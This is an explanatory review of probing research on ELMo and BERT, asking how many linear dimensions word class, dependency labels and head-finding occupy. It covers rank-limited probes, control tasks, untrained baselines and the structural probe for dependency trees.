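# Linear subspaces for linguistic features in ELMo and BERT

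## ELMo, BERT and what it means for a feature to lie in a subspace

ELMo and BERT are language models from 2018 that turn each word of a sentence into a vector, an ordered list of several hundred numbers. They learn only by predicting words from the surrounding text, without being taught grammar. Yet a small classifier given only a word's vector can usually tell whether the word is a noun or a verb, singular or plural, the subject of its verb or the object. A linear subspace for such a feature is a set of directions, often few, in the vector space from which a classifier can recover the feature. Hernandez and Andreas found in *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations* (2021) that ten or fewer directions are enough for word class and for grammatical role. Researchers studying newer models call the general idea the linear representation hypothesis. *Geometrically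 Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes it as the hypothesis that concepts form linear subspaces in a model's representations.

### The two models

Before ELMo, most word vectors were static. Each word in the vocabulary had one vector, so *bark* had the same vector whether it meant a dog's bark or a tree's. A contextualised representation is a vector that a model computes for a word in a particular sentence, so the same word has different vectors in different sentences. In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) compared the vectors of the same word across sentences and found that they become less similar in the higher layers of both ELMo and BERT. On average, a single fixed vector could account for less than 5% of the variation in a word's vectors, after correcting for the tendency of any two words' vectors to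 point in roughly similar directions.

Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018), in *Deep contextualized word representations*, built ELMo from three layers. The lowest works from spelling alone: a convolutional network scans the letters of a word for 2,048 learned patterns and condenses the result to 512 numbers. Above it are two layers of LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which go through a sentence one word at a time and carry a running state along. Each of these layers has one LSTM that runs from left to right and another that runs from right to left. Both give 512 numbers per word, and the layer's output joins them into 1,024. For a text of words t₁, …, t_N, training maximises

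Σₖ [ log p(tₖ | t₁, …, tₖ₋₁) + log p(tₖ | tₖ₊₁, …, t_N) ],

which rewards the forward half for predicting each next word and the backward half for predicting each previous one. The two halves meet only when the model joins their outputs. In *The dog chases cats*, the forward half of the vector for *dog* therefore contains nothing about *chases*.

Unlike ELMo, BERT (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) combines left and right context in every layer. It is a transformer, a network in which each layer updates the vector at every position with a weighted mix of information from all positions. BERT-base, the smaller of the two versions, has a word layer and 12 transformer layers, each with 768 numbers per position. It splits text into pieces from a vocabulary of 30,000, so a rare word may occupy several positions. The word layer adds together three vectors, which represent the piece, its position,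 and which of two stretches of text it belongs to.

BERT learns mainly by filling in blanks. The training program picks 15% of the positions at random. It replaces the piece at each one with a mask marker 80% of the time and with a random piece 10% of the time, and leaves it unchanged the other 10%. The model then predicts the original piece. Its final vector at that position feeds an output layer that gives a probability to every entry in the vocabulary, so editing that vector directly affects the prediction. In a second training task, the model predicts whether one stretch of text followed another in the source.

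Studies of both models usually number the word layer 0 and treat it as a baseline, because it has no information from neighbouring words.

Both models are small by current standards (BERT-base has 110 million parameters) and free to download. Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019) studied them in *What do you learn from context?* because their weights and code were available, and that reason still applies. In *The Grammar of Transformers*, Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026) reviewed 337 articles on syntax in transformer models and found that 30% of the results came from BERT alone and 58% from BERT and its variants. They attribute this to BERT's early release, strong performance and suitability for many kinds of question, though they also call it an over-focus. Their review excluded ELMo because it is not a transformer, but researchers still use it. *Multi-Task Learning by using Contextualized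 Word Representations for Syntactic Parsing* (2026) describes a new ELMo model, trained on 220 million tokens for parsing a language with rich word endings.

### The features of a short sentence

Most of the evidence concerns a few grammatical features, which a sentence of four words is enough to show.

| Word | Part-of-speech tag | Head | Dependency label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | DT (determiner) | dog | det (determiner) |
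| dog | NN (noun, singular or mass) | chases | nsubj (nominal subject) |
| chases | VBZ (verb, third person singular present) | none | none |
| cats | NNS (noun, plural) | chases | dobj (direct object) |

The tags come from the Penn Treebank, a collection of over 4.5 million words of American English described in *Building a Large Annotated Corpus of English* (Marcus, Santorini and Marcinkiewicz, 1993). A program tagged each word, and human annotators corrected the errors. The scheme has 36 tags for words and 12 for punctuation and currency signs. Hernandez and Andreas use 45 tags.

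This scheme has no separate labels for number and tense, which have to be inferred from contrasts between tags. The contrast between NN (*dog*) and NNS (*dogs*) shows number, and the contrast between VBZ (*chases*) and VBD (*chased*), the past-tense tag, shows tense. VBZ also marks number, since a plural subject would take *chase*, tagged VBP. A classifier that separates all the verb tags therefore captures several features at once.

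A word's tag also depends on its context. The Treebank gives *both* four different tags: predeterminer in *both the boys*, adverb in *the boys both*, plural noun in *both of the boys* and conjunction in *both boys and girls*. A static vector for *both* is the same in all four phrases, so a classifier can't tell them apart from it alone.

The last two columns of the table follow dependency grammar, which describes a sentence as a set of links between pairs of words. A dependency edge links a word to its grammatical head, and the dependency label names the link. *Stanford typed dependencies manual* (de Marneffe and Manning, 2008) defines 55 such relations for English. In the basic version of the scheme, every word has exactly one head, apart from the head of the whole sentence, so the links form a tree. The label gives the word's role in the sentence. In *Cats chase the dog*, for example, *Cats*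 is the subject and *dog* is the object. Predicting the edge is harder than predicting the label, because the classifier has to pick the head from among all the other words in the sentence. For the label, it receives the correct pair of words and chooses from a fixed set, which has 45 labels in Hernandez and Andreas's experiments.

### Directions, subspaces and neurons

A vector of D numbers is a point in a space of D dimensions, or equally an arrow from the origin to that point. D is 768 for BERT-base and 1,024 for ELMo's LSTM layers. In this literature a neuron is one coordinate of the vector, the 5th or the 300th number in the list. (Transformers also have units inside their feed-forward blocks, which often go by the same name; here they are "feed-forward neurons".)

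A direction is a vector u of length 1. The dot product r·u = r₁u₁ + … + r_D u_D is a single number that measures how far a representation r extends along u. A subspace is the set of all vectors that can be made by scaling and adding a few chosen directions. One direction gives a line through the origin, and two independent directions give a plane.

A linear map from D numbers to d numbers is a table of weights with d rows, and each output number is the dot product of the input vector r with one row. The rank of the map is the number of independent directions it keeps, which is at most d. The map removes any part of r that is at right angles to all the rows.

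The projection of r onto a subspace is the part of r that lies inside it. For a subspace with perpendicular unit directions b₁, …, b_k, this part is

r_B = (r·b₁) b₁ + … + (r·b_k) b_k.

Null-space projection instead deletes r_B and keeps r − r_B. Strictly, applying a projection twice gives the same result as applying it once. Hernandez and Andreas say in a footnote that they use the word more loosely, for any linear map down to d dimensions, and for their purpose only the rank matters.

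To illustrate how these notions differ, suppose a model has three neurons and grammatical number lies along u = (1, 1, 0)/√2, with plural nouns on the positive side and singular nouns on the negative side.

| Noun | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | r·u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 1 | −3 | 5 | −√2 |
| dogs | 3 | −1 | 5 | √2 |
| cat | −3 | 1 | 2 | −√2 |
| cats | −1 | 3 | 2 | √2 |
| mice | 1 | 1 | 4 | √2 |

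Number has one dimension here, because one direction is enough to read it. The sign of r·u is right for all five nouns. Reading number from individual neurons takes two, because no rule that looks at only one neuron can get all five nouns right. Neuron 1 has the value 1 for both *dog* and *mice*, neuron 2 has the value 1 for both *cat* and *mice*, and neuron 3 does not distinguish *dog* from *dogs*.

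"Low-dimensional" and "held by few neurons" are thus separate claims. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees in the plane of the first two neurons would put number on a single neuron, but the subspace would still be the same line. In BERT-base, a single direction can have weight on all 768 neurons. A feature held by three neurons lies in a subspace of at most three dimensions, but a feature in a three-dimensional subspace may need hundreds of neurons. A subspace is axis-aligned if a few neurons span it, and a feature is distributed if its directions have weight on many neurons. Hernandez and Andreas found that the features they studied in BERT were mostly distributed.

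The difference matters when someone tries to delete a feature. Null-space projection along u turns *dog* and *dogs* into the same vector, (2, −2, 5), and *cat* and *cats* into (−2, 2, 2). This removes number and keeps everything else about the two animals. Setting neurons 1 and 2 to zero would also remove number, but it would erase whatever the model stored along (1, −1, 0) too.

Researchers had found low-dimensional subspaces in word vectors before Hernandez and Andreas. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) took ten word pairs, such as *she* and *he*, in static 300-dimensional vectors. A single direction explained most of the variance in the differences between paired words. In *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*, Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019) trained a linear map that reduced BERT's vectors from 768 dimensions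 to 128. Their accuracy at telling word senses apart barely changed, from 71.3% to 71.2%. But a random map of the same size still reached 69.6%, so much of the result is explained by how little any such map loses.

### Reading a feature and using it

Researchers usually look for a feature with a probe. In the method Belinkov (2021) describes in *Probing Classifiers*, they feed sentences to a trained model, record its representations at some layer, and train a separate classifier to predict a linguistic label from them. The representations are frozen, meaning that the model does not change while the probe learns. A linear probe computes one weighted sum of the neurons for each label and picks the label with the highest sum. Other probes are small neural networks, which can draw curved boundaries between labels.

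A feature can lie in a linear subspace without its values being linearly separable. Suppose singular nouns had the value 0 along a direction u and plural nouns had either −1 or 1. Grammatical number would still lie on a line, but no single cut-off would separate the two groups. Hernandez and Andreas therefore use a linear map to select the subspace and a small neural network to predict the feature from the map's output.

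A probe can also reach high accuracy by memorising which label goes with which word. A control task tests for this by keeping the form of the linguistic task but assigning labels to words at random, so that a probe can solve it only by memorising. A probe that scores far better on the linguistic task than on the control is probably using information in the representation.

Even then, the model might not use what the probe has found. Suppose the three-neuron model chooses between *chase* and *chases* by a dot product q·r with the noun's vector r, where a positive score favours *chase*. If q = (1, 1, 0), every plural noun scores 2 and every singular noun −2. Null-space projection along u reduces all these scores to 0, so the model can no longer match the verb to the noun. But if q = (1, −1, 0), *dog* and *dogs* both score 4, and the projection doesn't change their scores. The probe is perfect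 in both cases because it depends only on r.

Experiments have shown that a trained model's representations can encode a property that the model makes little or no use of. Belinkov describes an experiment he ran with Abhilasha Ravichander and Eduard Hovy, in which every training example had the same value of some linguistic property. Probes could still read the property from the representations, although it was of no use for the model's task. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports a clearer case in transformers trained on sequences of balanced brackets, where the depth of nesting at each point is known exactly. Probes could recover depth and distance, but deleting the subspaces they read from had almost no effect on the models' behaviour. The same happened with sentences built from templates.

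A probe's weights alone are not enough to show which features drive a model's output. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examines a probe for truthfulness in a language model, after splitting the model's activations into many features. The features closest to the probe's direction were poor indicators of what drove the model's answers. Features chosen by both their closeness to that direction and how they activate changed the answers in 17.6% of cases, nearly three times as often as features chosen by closeness alone.

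Researchers can settle whether a model uses a feature by intervening on the representation, which means editing it and checking whether the output changes. Graichen and colleagues found that only 19% of studies do this.

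## Evidence from rank-limited probes: how many dimensions word class and dependency role need

A rank-limited probe receives a word's representation only after a linear map has reduced it to d numbers. If a probe does about as well with 6 numbers per word as with all 768, six directions are enough to read the feature. Hernandez and Andreas trained such probes on ELMo and BERT for many values of d and found that predicting part-of-speech tags takes 4 to 10 dimensions, predicting dependency labels takes 3 to 6, and finding a word's grammatical head takes 11 to 21.

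### The criterion and the search

Hernandez and Andreas define the dimension of a feature by comparing two probes. Let R be the representations of all the words in a corpus, f(W) their correct labels, and S a probe's accuracy on sentences outside its training set. The probe g works on the full vectors of D numbers, and the probe g′ works on vectors that a linear map Π_d has reduced to d numbers. The dimension of the feature is the smallest d for which some Π_d and g′ satisfy

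S(g(R), f(W)) − S(g′(Π_d R), f(W)) ≤ α.

They set the tolerance α to 0.05, so the reduced probe may get up to 5 more words in every hundred wrong.

Gradient descent, the usual way to train a network, can't search for d directly. It works by making small changes to continuous weights, and d is a whole number. Hernandez and Andreas therefore try the values one at a time, first 1 to 32 and then 64, 128 and so on up to D. For each value they train the linear map and the probe together, so that the map comes to keep the directions most useful to the probe. The probe is a network with two layers of weights,

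MLP(x) = softmax(W₂ ReLU(W₁x)),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and softmax turns the final scores into probabilities. Because the probe is a network, the labels don't have to be linearly separable within the subspace.

The sentences and labels come from the Penn Treebank, with its standard division into training, development and test sets. Hernandez and Andreas use three tasks:

- **Tags.** The input is one word's vector, and the probe chooses among 45 part-of-speech tags.
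- **Labels.** The input joins the vectors of two words that have a dependency edge between them, and the probe chooses among 45 dependency labels.
- **Heads.** The input again joins two vectors, but the probe has to work out whether an edge exists. It estimates the probability that one word is the head of the other. To find the head of *dog* in *The dog chases cats*, it has to compare *The*, *chases* and *cats* as candidates.

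### Results by layer

The table gives the accuracy of the reduced probe, followed by the number of dimensions. A probe on the full vectors can be up to 5 points more accurate.

| Layer | Tags | Labels | Heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo 0 | 92% / 6 | 86% / 5 | 37% / 11 |
| ELMo 1 | 93% / 5 | 93% / 3 | 84% / 13 |
| ELMo 2 | 93% / 6 | 92% / 4 | 79% / 21 |
| BERT 0 | 81% / 4 | 83% / 6 | 60% / 13 |
| BERT 1 | 84% / 5 | 88% / 6 | 71% / 17 |
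| BERT 4 | 88% / 6 | 90% / 5 | 77% / 13 |
| BERT 8 | 88% / 7 | 90% / 5 | 81% / 13 |
| BERT 12 | 85% / 10 | 88% / 6 | 76% / 20 |

Hernandez and Andreas conclude that relations between words take up more dimensions than categories such as word class. If dimensions are counted per word, only head-finding supports this. Dependency labels also describe a relation, but they need fewer dimensions than word-class tags in six of the eight layers, and only one or two more in BERT's layers 0 and 1. However, as the criterion is written, the map reduces each word's vector separately to d dimensions, so the label probe receives 2d numbers for a pair of words. Counted per pair, labels need 6 to 12 numbers, more than tags need in every layer.

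Labels may be easy because they depend so much on word class. If one word of a pair is a determiner and the other a noun, the label is almost certainly *det*. ELMo's word layer has no information about the rest of the sentence, yet the probe still gets 86% of the labels right from it. It finds only 37% of heads from that layer, against 84% one layer up. Tags are also easier than parsing across the field. Graichen and colleagues fitted a regression to the accuracies in 147 probing studies. Other things being equal, accuracies were about 12 points higher for word class and other lexical properties. They were about 4 points lower for dependency parsing, but that difference was not statistically significant.

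In BERT, the number of dimensions needed for tags rises steadily with depth, from 4 to 10. Hernandez and Andreas take this as a sign that information becomes more spread out in deeper layers. But the number for labels stays at 5 or 6, and the number for heads goes up and down before reaching 20 in the last layer. Layers are also hard to compare because each has its own target accuracy. At layer 0, four dimensions give 81% accuracy, which is close to the best possible at that layer. At layer 8, seven dimensions give 88%, but four or fewer might be enough to reach 81%.

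### How exact the numbers are

A tolerance of 5 points is large for a task with few errors. A linear probe on the full vectors of ELMo's layer 1 tags 97% of words correctly. The five-dimensional probe on that layer tags 93%, so it makes more than twice as many errors. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, had already trained linear tag probes of limited rank on this layer. Their probe reached 97.0% with 10 dimensions and 97.2% without a limit. On this layer, 5 dimensions are therefore enough to tag most words correctly, and about 10 are enough to nearly match the accuracy of an unrestricted linear probe.

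The tolerance matters most for rare tags. A probe that never recognised a certain tag would mislabel only the words with that tag, so a dimension of 5 doesn't mean that five directions separate all 45 tags. The results also give little evidence about tense and number, which Hernandez and Andreas test in these experiments only through contrasts between tags. A tag probe could confuse some of the contrasting tags and still come within 5 points of the best accuracy. Other studies, which select neurons or remove subspaces, probe tense or number alone.

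Each number in the table also comes from a single training run. Hernandez and Andreas say that d changed little between random restarts in their preliminary experiments, but they don't report how much. Their linear probes give some idea of the noise. For head-finding in BERT's layer 0, a probe on the full vectors scored 46%, and one limited to 13 dimensions scored 50%. The full probe can represent everything the smaller one can, so its lower score must be due to training, for example to overfitting. If training alone can shift accuracy by 4 points, a difference between 5 and 6 dimensions means little.

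A successful run shows that d dimensions are enough, but a run can fail even when d is large enough, because training may miss a better map. Hernandez and Andreas give the network's hidden layer the same size as its input. If "input" means the reduced vector, the network becomes narrower as d falls, so a failure at low d could also be due to the network's size rather than the subspace.

### Why a small dimension needs a comparison

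Even a single dimension can be enough to separate 45 tags. Suppose a linear map sent every word with tag number c to a point near c on a line. A probe could then give each tag the score

2cx − c² = x² − (x − c)²,

which is highest for the tag whose number is closest to the word's position x. This is a linear probe, with one weight and one constant for each tag. A network with enough hidden units could also handle tags whose words lie in several separate stretches of the line. Having 45 labels therefore sets no minimum for d.

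A linear probe for 45 tags computes 45 weighted sums, so it can use at most 45 directions, however long the vectors are. The full 768 dimensions are therefore also a poor baseline. Control tasks provide a better one by dividing the same words into 45 groups in a different way.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang construct a control task by giving each word in the vocabulary a random answer that stays the same wherever the word occurs. For tagging, they draw each word's answer from the 45 part-of-speech tags, with probabilities that roughly match the tags' frequencies in real text. *Dog* might be a preposition in every sentence, and *cats* a past-tense verb. A probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag, and it can only guess for words that never occurred in training. For head-finding, they randomly assign each word one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word of the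 sentence, or to the last.

They call the difference between a probe's accuracy on the real task and on the control its selectivity. These are their results for tags on ELMo's layer 1:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, 10 dimensions | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| Network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The network is far better than the linear probe at memorising random tags, but only 0.1 points better at predicting real ones. Limiting the linear probe to 10 dimensions lowered its score by 7.2 points on random tags and 0.2 on real ones, so the lost directions mostly helped it tell individual words apart.

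Hernandez and Andreas used the same controls for tags and heads. For labels, they randomly assigned each pair of words one of 45 labels. They then ran the same search for the smallest d. They compared dimensions instead of selectivity to find out whether a subspace contains any usable information, however complex its form.

| Layer | Random tags | Random labels | Head-finding control |
|---|---|---|---|
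| ELMo 0 | 95% / 256 | 55% / 512 | 76% / 13 |
| ELMo 1 | 88% / 256 | 40% / 512 | 82% / 17 |
| ELMo 2 | 82% / 256 | 33% / 256 | 78% / 23 |
| BERT 0 | 77% / 26 | 47% / 256 | 80% / 7 |
| BERT 1 | 80% / 128 | 43% / 256 | 80% / 9 |
| BERT 4 | 80% / 128 | 38% / 256 | 79% / 10 |
| BERT 8 | 75% / 256 | 25% / 64 | 71% / 12 |
| BERT 12 | 68% / 256 | 20% / 24 | 65% / 11 |

For tags and labels, the random version needs more dimensions than the real one in every layer, usually at least 20 times as many. The larger figures are approximate because the search doubles d at each step above 32, so a result of 256 means that 128 dimensions were too few.

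Random tags don't fit into a few dimensions as real tags do, because words with the same random tag are scattered instead of lying together along a few directions. This is evidence that the low dimension of real tags comes from grammar and not just from the tendency of vectors in these models to point in similar directions.

The controls don't show that grammar is special in needing few dimensions. A random tag groups thousands of unrelated words, and almost any sensible grouping, such as by topic, might need fewer dimensions. Showing that low dimension is specific to linguistic features, as Hernandez and Andreas write, would require controls that are meaningful but not grammatical.

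Describing the words within a class takes many more dimensions than telling the classes apart. In *What Does Each Part of Speech Need?*, Xue, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained static vectors on text tagged by part of speech, then measured how well the similarity of two verbs' vectors matched people's similarity ratings. The correlation was 0.30 with 100 dimensions and 0.37 with 300, so the dimensions beyond the first 100 still carried useful information about verbs.

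The head-finding control doesn't fit the pattern. In BERT it needs 7 to 12 dimensions, fewer than real head-finding in every layer, and in ELMo it needs only two to four more. Hernandez and Andreas suggest that the control is too easy because it has only three possible rules. Storing one of three rules takes at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits per word, compared with up to log₂ 45 ≈ 5.5 bits for a random tag. As support, they note that linear probes do worse on this control, but at equal rank the difference is only 1 to 9 points. Whatever the reason, the control offers no evidence that 11 to 21 dimensions is a small number for head-finding.

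### Untrained BERT

Hernandez and Andreas also repeated the search on a BERT model with random weights, to see how much of the result depends on training.

| Layer | Tags | Labels | Heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained 0 | 74% / 14 | 13% / 4 | 52% / 18 |
| Untrained 1 | 72% / 14 | 12% / 3 | 50% / 15 |
| Untrained 4 | 73% / 13 | 12% / 3 | 48% / 14 |
| Untrained 8 | 68% / 9 | 13% / 6 | 43% / 12 |
| Untrained 12 | 69% / 12 | 12% / 6 | 36% / 6 |

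For part-of-speech tags, the trained model is more accurate than the untrained one and needs fewer dimensions in every layer. The difference in dimensions is large at layer 0 (4 against 14) and small at layer 12 (10 against 12). For dependency labels, the untrained model needs 3 to 6 dimensions, about as few as the trained one (5 or 6), but its accuracy is 12% or 13%, compared with 83% to 90% for the trained model. A few dimensions are enough to match the full vectors when the full vectors also give poor results, so a low dimension count means little unless accuracy is high. This also explains why random labels need only 24 dimensions in the last layer of trained BERT, where accuracy is 20%.

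Some of the untrained results are hard to explain. At layer 0, a random vector encodes only the word and its position in the sentence. A probe that gets 74% of real tags right from such vectors must have memorised the tags of many individual words (or of the pieces BERT splits them into). It should then memorise random tags too, but it got only 9% of them right. The label results are also surprisingly low, since recognising *the* should be enough to get many *det* labels right.

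Hewitt and Liang's untrained baseline, which put LSTM layers with random weights on top of ELMo's trained word layer, behaved more as one would expect. A linear probe on it got 96.3% of real tags right and about 76% of random ones. Some of Hernandez and Andreas's probes on untrained BERT may have failed to train, but they ran each setting only once, so there is no way to tell.

Accuracy alone can miss differences between trained and untrained ELMo. On ELMo's trained layer 2, the linear probe reached 96.6% accuracy, hardly better than on the untrained baseline, but its selectivity was 31.4, compared with 20.6 for the baseline. The probe was much worse at memorising random tags from the trained vectors, so it probably depended less on recognising individual words.

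### If the vectors contain the whole sentence

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, question whether probing can reveal anything about a representation at all. They measure what a representation R contains about a tag T by the mutual information

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R),

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the tag in advance and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once R is known. Processing can lose information about T but never add any. They also assume that BERT never produces the same vector for two words in different contexts. There are only countably many sentences and uncountably many possible vectors, so an exact match would be an extraordinary coincidence. One can then in principle recover the sentence S from its vectors, and

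I(T; S) ≥ I(T; BERT(S)) ≥ I(T; BERT⁻¹(BERT(S))) = I(T; S).

The first and last terms are equal, so the vectors contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. The proof doesn't depend on training, so it also applies to a model with random weights.

A rank-limited probe with unlimited capacity and data could read any feature from a single dimension. Two different vectors r and r′ have the same dot product with a direction u only if u is perpendicular to r − r′. With countably many vectors, almost every direction is perpendicular to none of these differences, so it gives every word in every sentence its own number, from which the probe could read the feature. By Hernandez and Andreas's criterion, every task, including the random ones, would then have a dimension of 1.

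The reported dimensions therefore depend on the probe. They are the number of directions a two-layer network needs when it learns from the Penn Treebank. They are still informative, since the same network with the same data needs 4 to 10 dimensions for real tags and 26 to 256 for random ones. Pimentel and colleagues accept that BERT may make grammatical information easier to extract, and they recommend defining ease of extraction more rigorously. The number of dimensions needed to reach a given accuracy is one way to measure it.

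They also criticise control tasks. In a control task *love* is always a noun or always a verb, although in real text it can be either. The ideal probe is just a lookup table, and they see no reason to penalise memorisation, since people also have to memorise words. They prefer to compare BERT with static vectors, which show how much the word alone reveals. For English, these are the bits of uncertainty that remained with the multilingual version of BERT and with fastText, a set of static vectors:

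| Task | Uncertainty in advance | Left with fastText | Left with BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tags | 3.61 | 0.39 | 0.23 |
| Labels | 4.48 | 1.00 | 0.45 |

On tags, BERT did better than fastText in only five of eleven languages. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that word class is a poor test of what context contributes. Hernandez and Andreas's results for ELMo agree, with tag accuracy rising only from 92% at the word layer to 93% above it. For English labels, Pimentel and colleagues describe BERT's gain as 12% of the total uncertainty, but BERT removes more than half of the uncertainty that fastText leaves.

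A probe might also rely on neighbouring words instead of grammar. In *The dog*, *The* is a strong sign that the next word is a noun or an adjective. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, trained small networks to identify a word's neighbours from its vector alone. The networks identified the next word correctly 62% of the time from BERT's layer 3, about 44% from ELMo's layer 1, and only about 12% from the word layers.

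Kunz and Kuhlmann argue that a probe may learn the task itself from information about neighbouring words that the representation preserves. In their view, control tasks can't rule this out, because their random tags don't depend on the neighbouring words. Comparisons with untrained models can't either, because those models may preserve less information about the neighbours. Limiting the probe's capacity doesn't rule it out either, since nobody has proved that a limited probe is too weak to learn the task by itself.

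The small number of dimensions makes one version of their explanation less likely, namely that the tag probe identifies the exact neighbouring word. That would probably take about as many dimensions as identifying the word itself, which the random tags suggest is far more than ten. A six-dimensional tag probe could still use the neighbour's general type, such as whether it is a determiner.

### Linear and network probes at the same rank

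To test whether the labels are also linearly separable within these subspaces, Hernandez and Andreas trained a linear probe in place of the network, using the same number of dimensions. The table gives the network's accuracy first and the linear probe's second.

| Layer | Tags | Labels | Heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo 0 | 92 / 93 | 86 / 85 | 37 / 35 |
| ELMo 1 | 93 / 94 | 93 / 91 | 84 / 80 |
| ELMo 2 | 93 / 93 | 92 / 91 | 79 / 72 |
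| BERT 0 | 81 / 81 | 83 / 79 | 60 / 50 |
| BERT 1 | 84 / 85 | 88 / 86 | 71 / 63 |
| BERT 4 | 88 / 88 | 90 / 89 | 77 / 74 |
| BERT 8 | 88 / 87 | 90 / 89 | 81 / 75 |
| BERT 12 | 85 / 85 | 88 / 86 | 76 / 72 |

Hernandez and Andreas conclude in a footnote that the encodings are "low-dimensional but nonlinear". For tags, these figures don't support that, because the two probes are never more than a point apart and the linear one is ahead in three layers. For labels, the network leads by 1 to 4 points, but most of that is within the noise of single runs. Its lead is clear only for heads, at 2 to 10 points. Elsewhere in the paper, Hernandez and Andreas describe the differences as small and suggest that most of the relevant variables are linear.

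The network leads by much more on the random tasks, by 2 to 18 points for tags and 3 to 34 for labels. Its extra capacity mostly helps it memorise, as Hewitt and Liang also found.

"Linear" probably has a looser meaning for head-finding. Suppose a probe scored each candidate by adding one number for the candidate and one for the word whose head it is looking for. The second number would be the same for all the candidates, so the probe would favour the same head for nearly every word in the sentence, and it could not reach 80%. Hewitt and Liang's simplest probe for this task is bilinear: it multiplies the two vectors through a table of weights A, giving the score hⱼᵀA hᵢ. Hernandez and Andreas call theirs only a linear classifier, but it must combine the two words in some similar way. What their comparison shows for heads is that a network can use something that this simpler combination misses.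 (The structural probe, a different approach to dependency trees, measures distances between words.)

A more accurate probe isn't always easier to interpret. Hewitt and Liang found that their network often gave the plural proper-noun tag to words like *Systems* in *Environmental Systems Co.*, which the Treebank tags as singular. The linear probe made this mistake much less often. They suggest that the network combined separate signs of plurality and proper names into a distinction that the representation itself may not make. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the more accurate probe should still be less misleading overall.

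Studies of newer models also find that linear probes predict grammatical features well, though these studies did not search for the smallest number of dimensions needed. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) tested how well probes predict inflection, such as plural or past tense, in 25 models ranging from BERT to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. For English, linear probes were about 90% to 100% accurate in all layers and were, on average, more selective than neural network probes. *Mechanistic Decomposition of Sentence Representations* (Tehenan, Natarajan and colleagues, 2025) studied three models that turn whole sentences into vectors. On the smallest model, a linear probe predicted part-of-speech tags with 89% accuracy and a neural network with 94%, a wider gap than Hernandez and Andreas found in any layer of ELMo or BERT. The network also had a modest lead on dependency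 labels.

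## Evidence from distance probes: dependency trees in a subspace

A distance probe tests whether the positions of a sentence's word vectors encode its whole dependency tree. *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (Hewitt and Manning, 2019) introduced the first one, the structural probe, a linear map that places words close together if they are close in the tree. It recovers 77% of dependency edges from ELMo and about 80% from BERT-base, and it stops improving at a rank of 64 or 128. That is several times the 11 to 21 dimensions that Hernandez and Andreas found were enough to identify a word's head.

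### How the structural probe works

The distance between two words in a tree, d_T(i, j), is the number of edges on the path between them. The probe consists of a single matrix B, which maps each word's vector h to k numbers. Its prediction for words i and j is the squared length

d_B(i, j) = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖².

Training looks for the B that minimises

Σ (1/n²) Σᵢ,ⱼ | d_T(i, j) − ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² |,

where the outer sum runs over sentences and n is the number of words in each. A sentence of n words has n² pairs, so the division keeps long sentences from dominating. The same B has to work for every sentence.

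In *Dogs often chase cats*, the verb is the head of the other three words. The last column below gives invented predictions like those a fairly good probe might make.

| Pair | Edges between them | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| often, chase | 1 | 0.8 |
| chase, cats | 1 | 1.1 |
| Dogs, chase | 1 | 1.2 |
| Dogs, often | 2 | 1.7 |
| Dogs, cats | 2 | 1.9 |
| often, cats | 2 | 2.3 |

To turn the predicted distances into a tree, a program links the closest pair of words, then the next closest, and so on, skipping any link that would close a loop, until all the words are connected. The result is the minimum spanning tree, the tree with the smallest total length. In this example, the three closest pairs form the correct tree, although none of the six predicted distances is exact.

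This tree has no direction, so it doesn't show that *chase* is the head. To find the head, Hewitt and Manning train a second matrix so that ‖Bhᵢ‖² matches a word's depth, the number of edges between it and the root of the tree. *Chase* has depth 0 and the other words have depth 1. When an edge connects two words, the shallower one is the head.

### Why the distance is squared

Hewitt and Manning found that squared distance worked better than plain distance, but they left the reason open. One reason, given by Coenen and colleagues, is that most trees don't fit into ordinary space with plain distances. Suppose *Dogs*, *often* and *cats* each had to be at distance 1 from *chase* and at distance 2 from each other. *Chase* would then lie halfway between *Dogs* and *cats*, and also halfway between *Dogs* and *often*. That would put *cats* and *often* at the same point, when they should be 2 apart.

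With squared distances the tree fits exactly. Put *chase* at the origin and give each edge its own perpendicular direction:

- chase = (0, 0, 0)
- Dogs = (1, 0, 0)
- often = (0, 1, 0)
- cats = (0, 0, 1)

The squared distance from *chase* to any other word is 1, and by Pythagoras the squared distance between any two of the others is 1 + 1 = 2.

The same construction works for any tree. It starts at the root and places each word one unit from its head, in a direction not used before. A path of m edges is then m perpendicular steps, so the squared distance between its ends is m. A tree of n words has n − 1 edges, so it needs n − 1 dimensions. A model could use random directions, because these are almost perpendicular in a space of many dimensions.

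BERT's vectors match this ideal only roughly. Coenen and colleagues measured the average squared length of each type of edge, which should always be 1. It ranged from about 1.2, for types such as verb particles, to about 2.5, for types such as passive auxiliaries.

### Accuracy and rank

Hewitt and Manning trained and tested their probes on the Penn Treebank. The table gives the percentage of undirected edges the distance probe placed correctly, the rank correlation between predicted and true distances, and how often the depth probe found the root.

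| Representation | Edges correct | Distance correlation | Root found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each word linked to the next | 48.9% | 0.58 | 2.9% |
| ELMo, word layer | 26.8% | 0.44 | 54.3% |
| ELMo, word layer averaged with neighbours | 51.7% | 0.61 | 54.3% |
| ELMo, word layer plus random LSTM | 59.8% | 0.73 | 64.4% |
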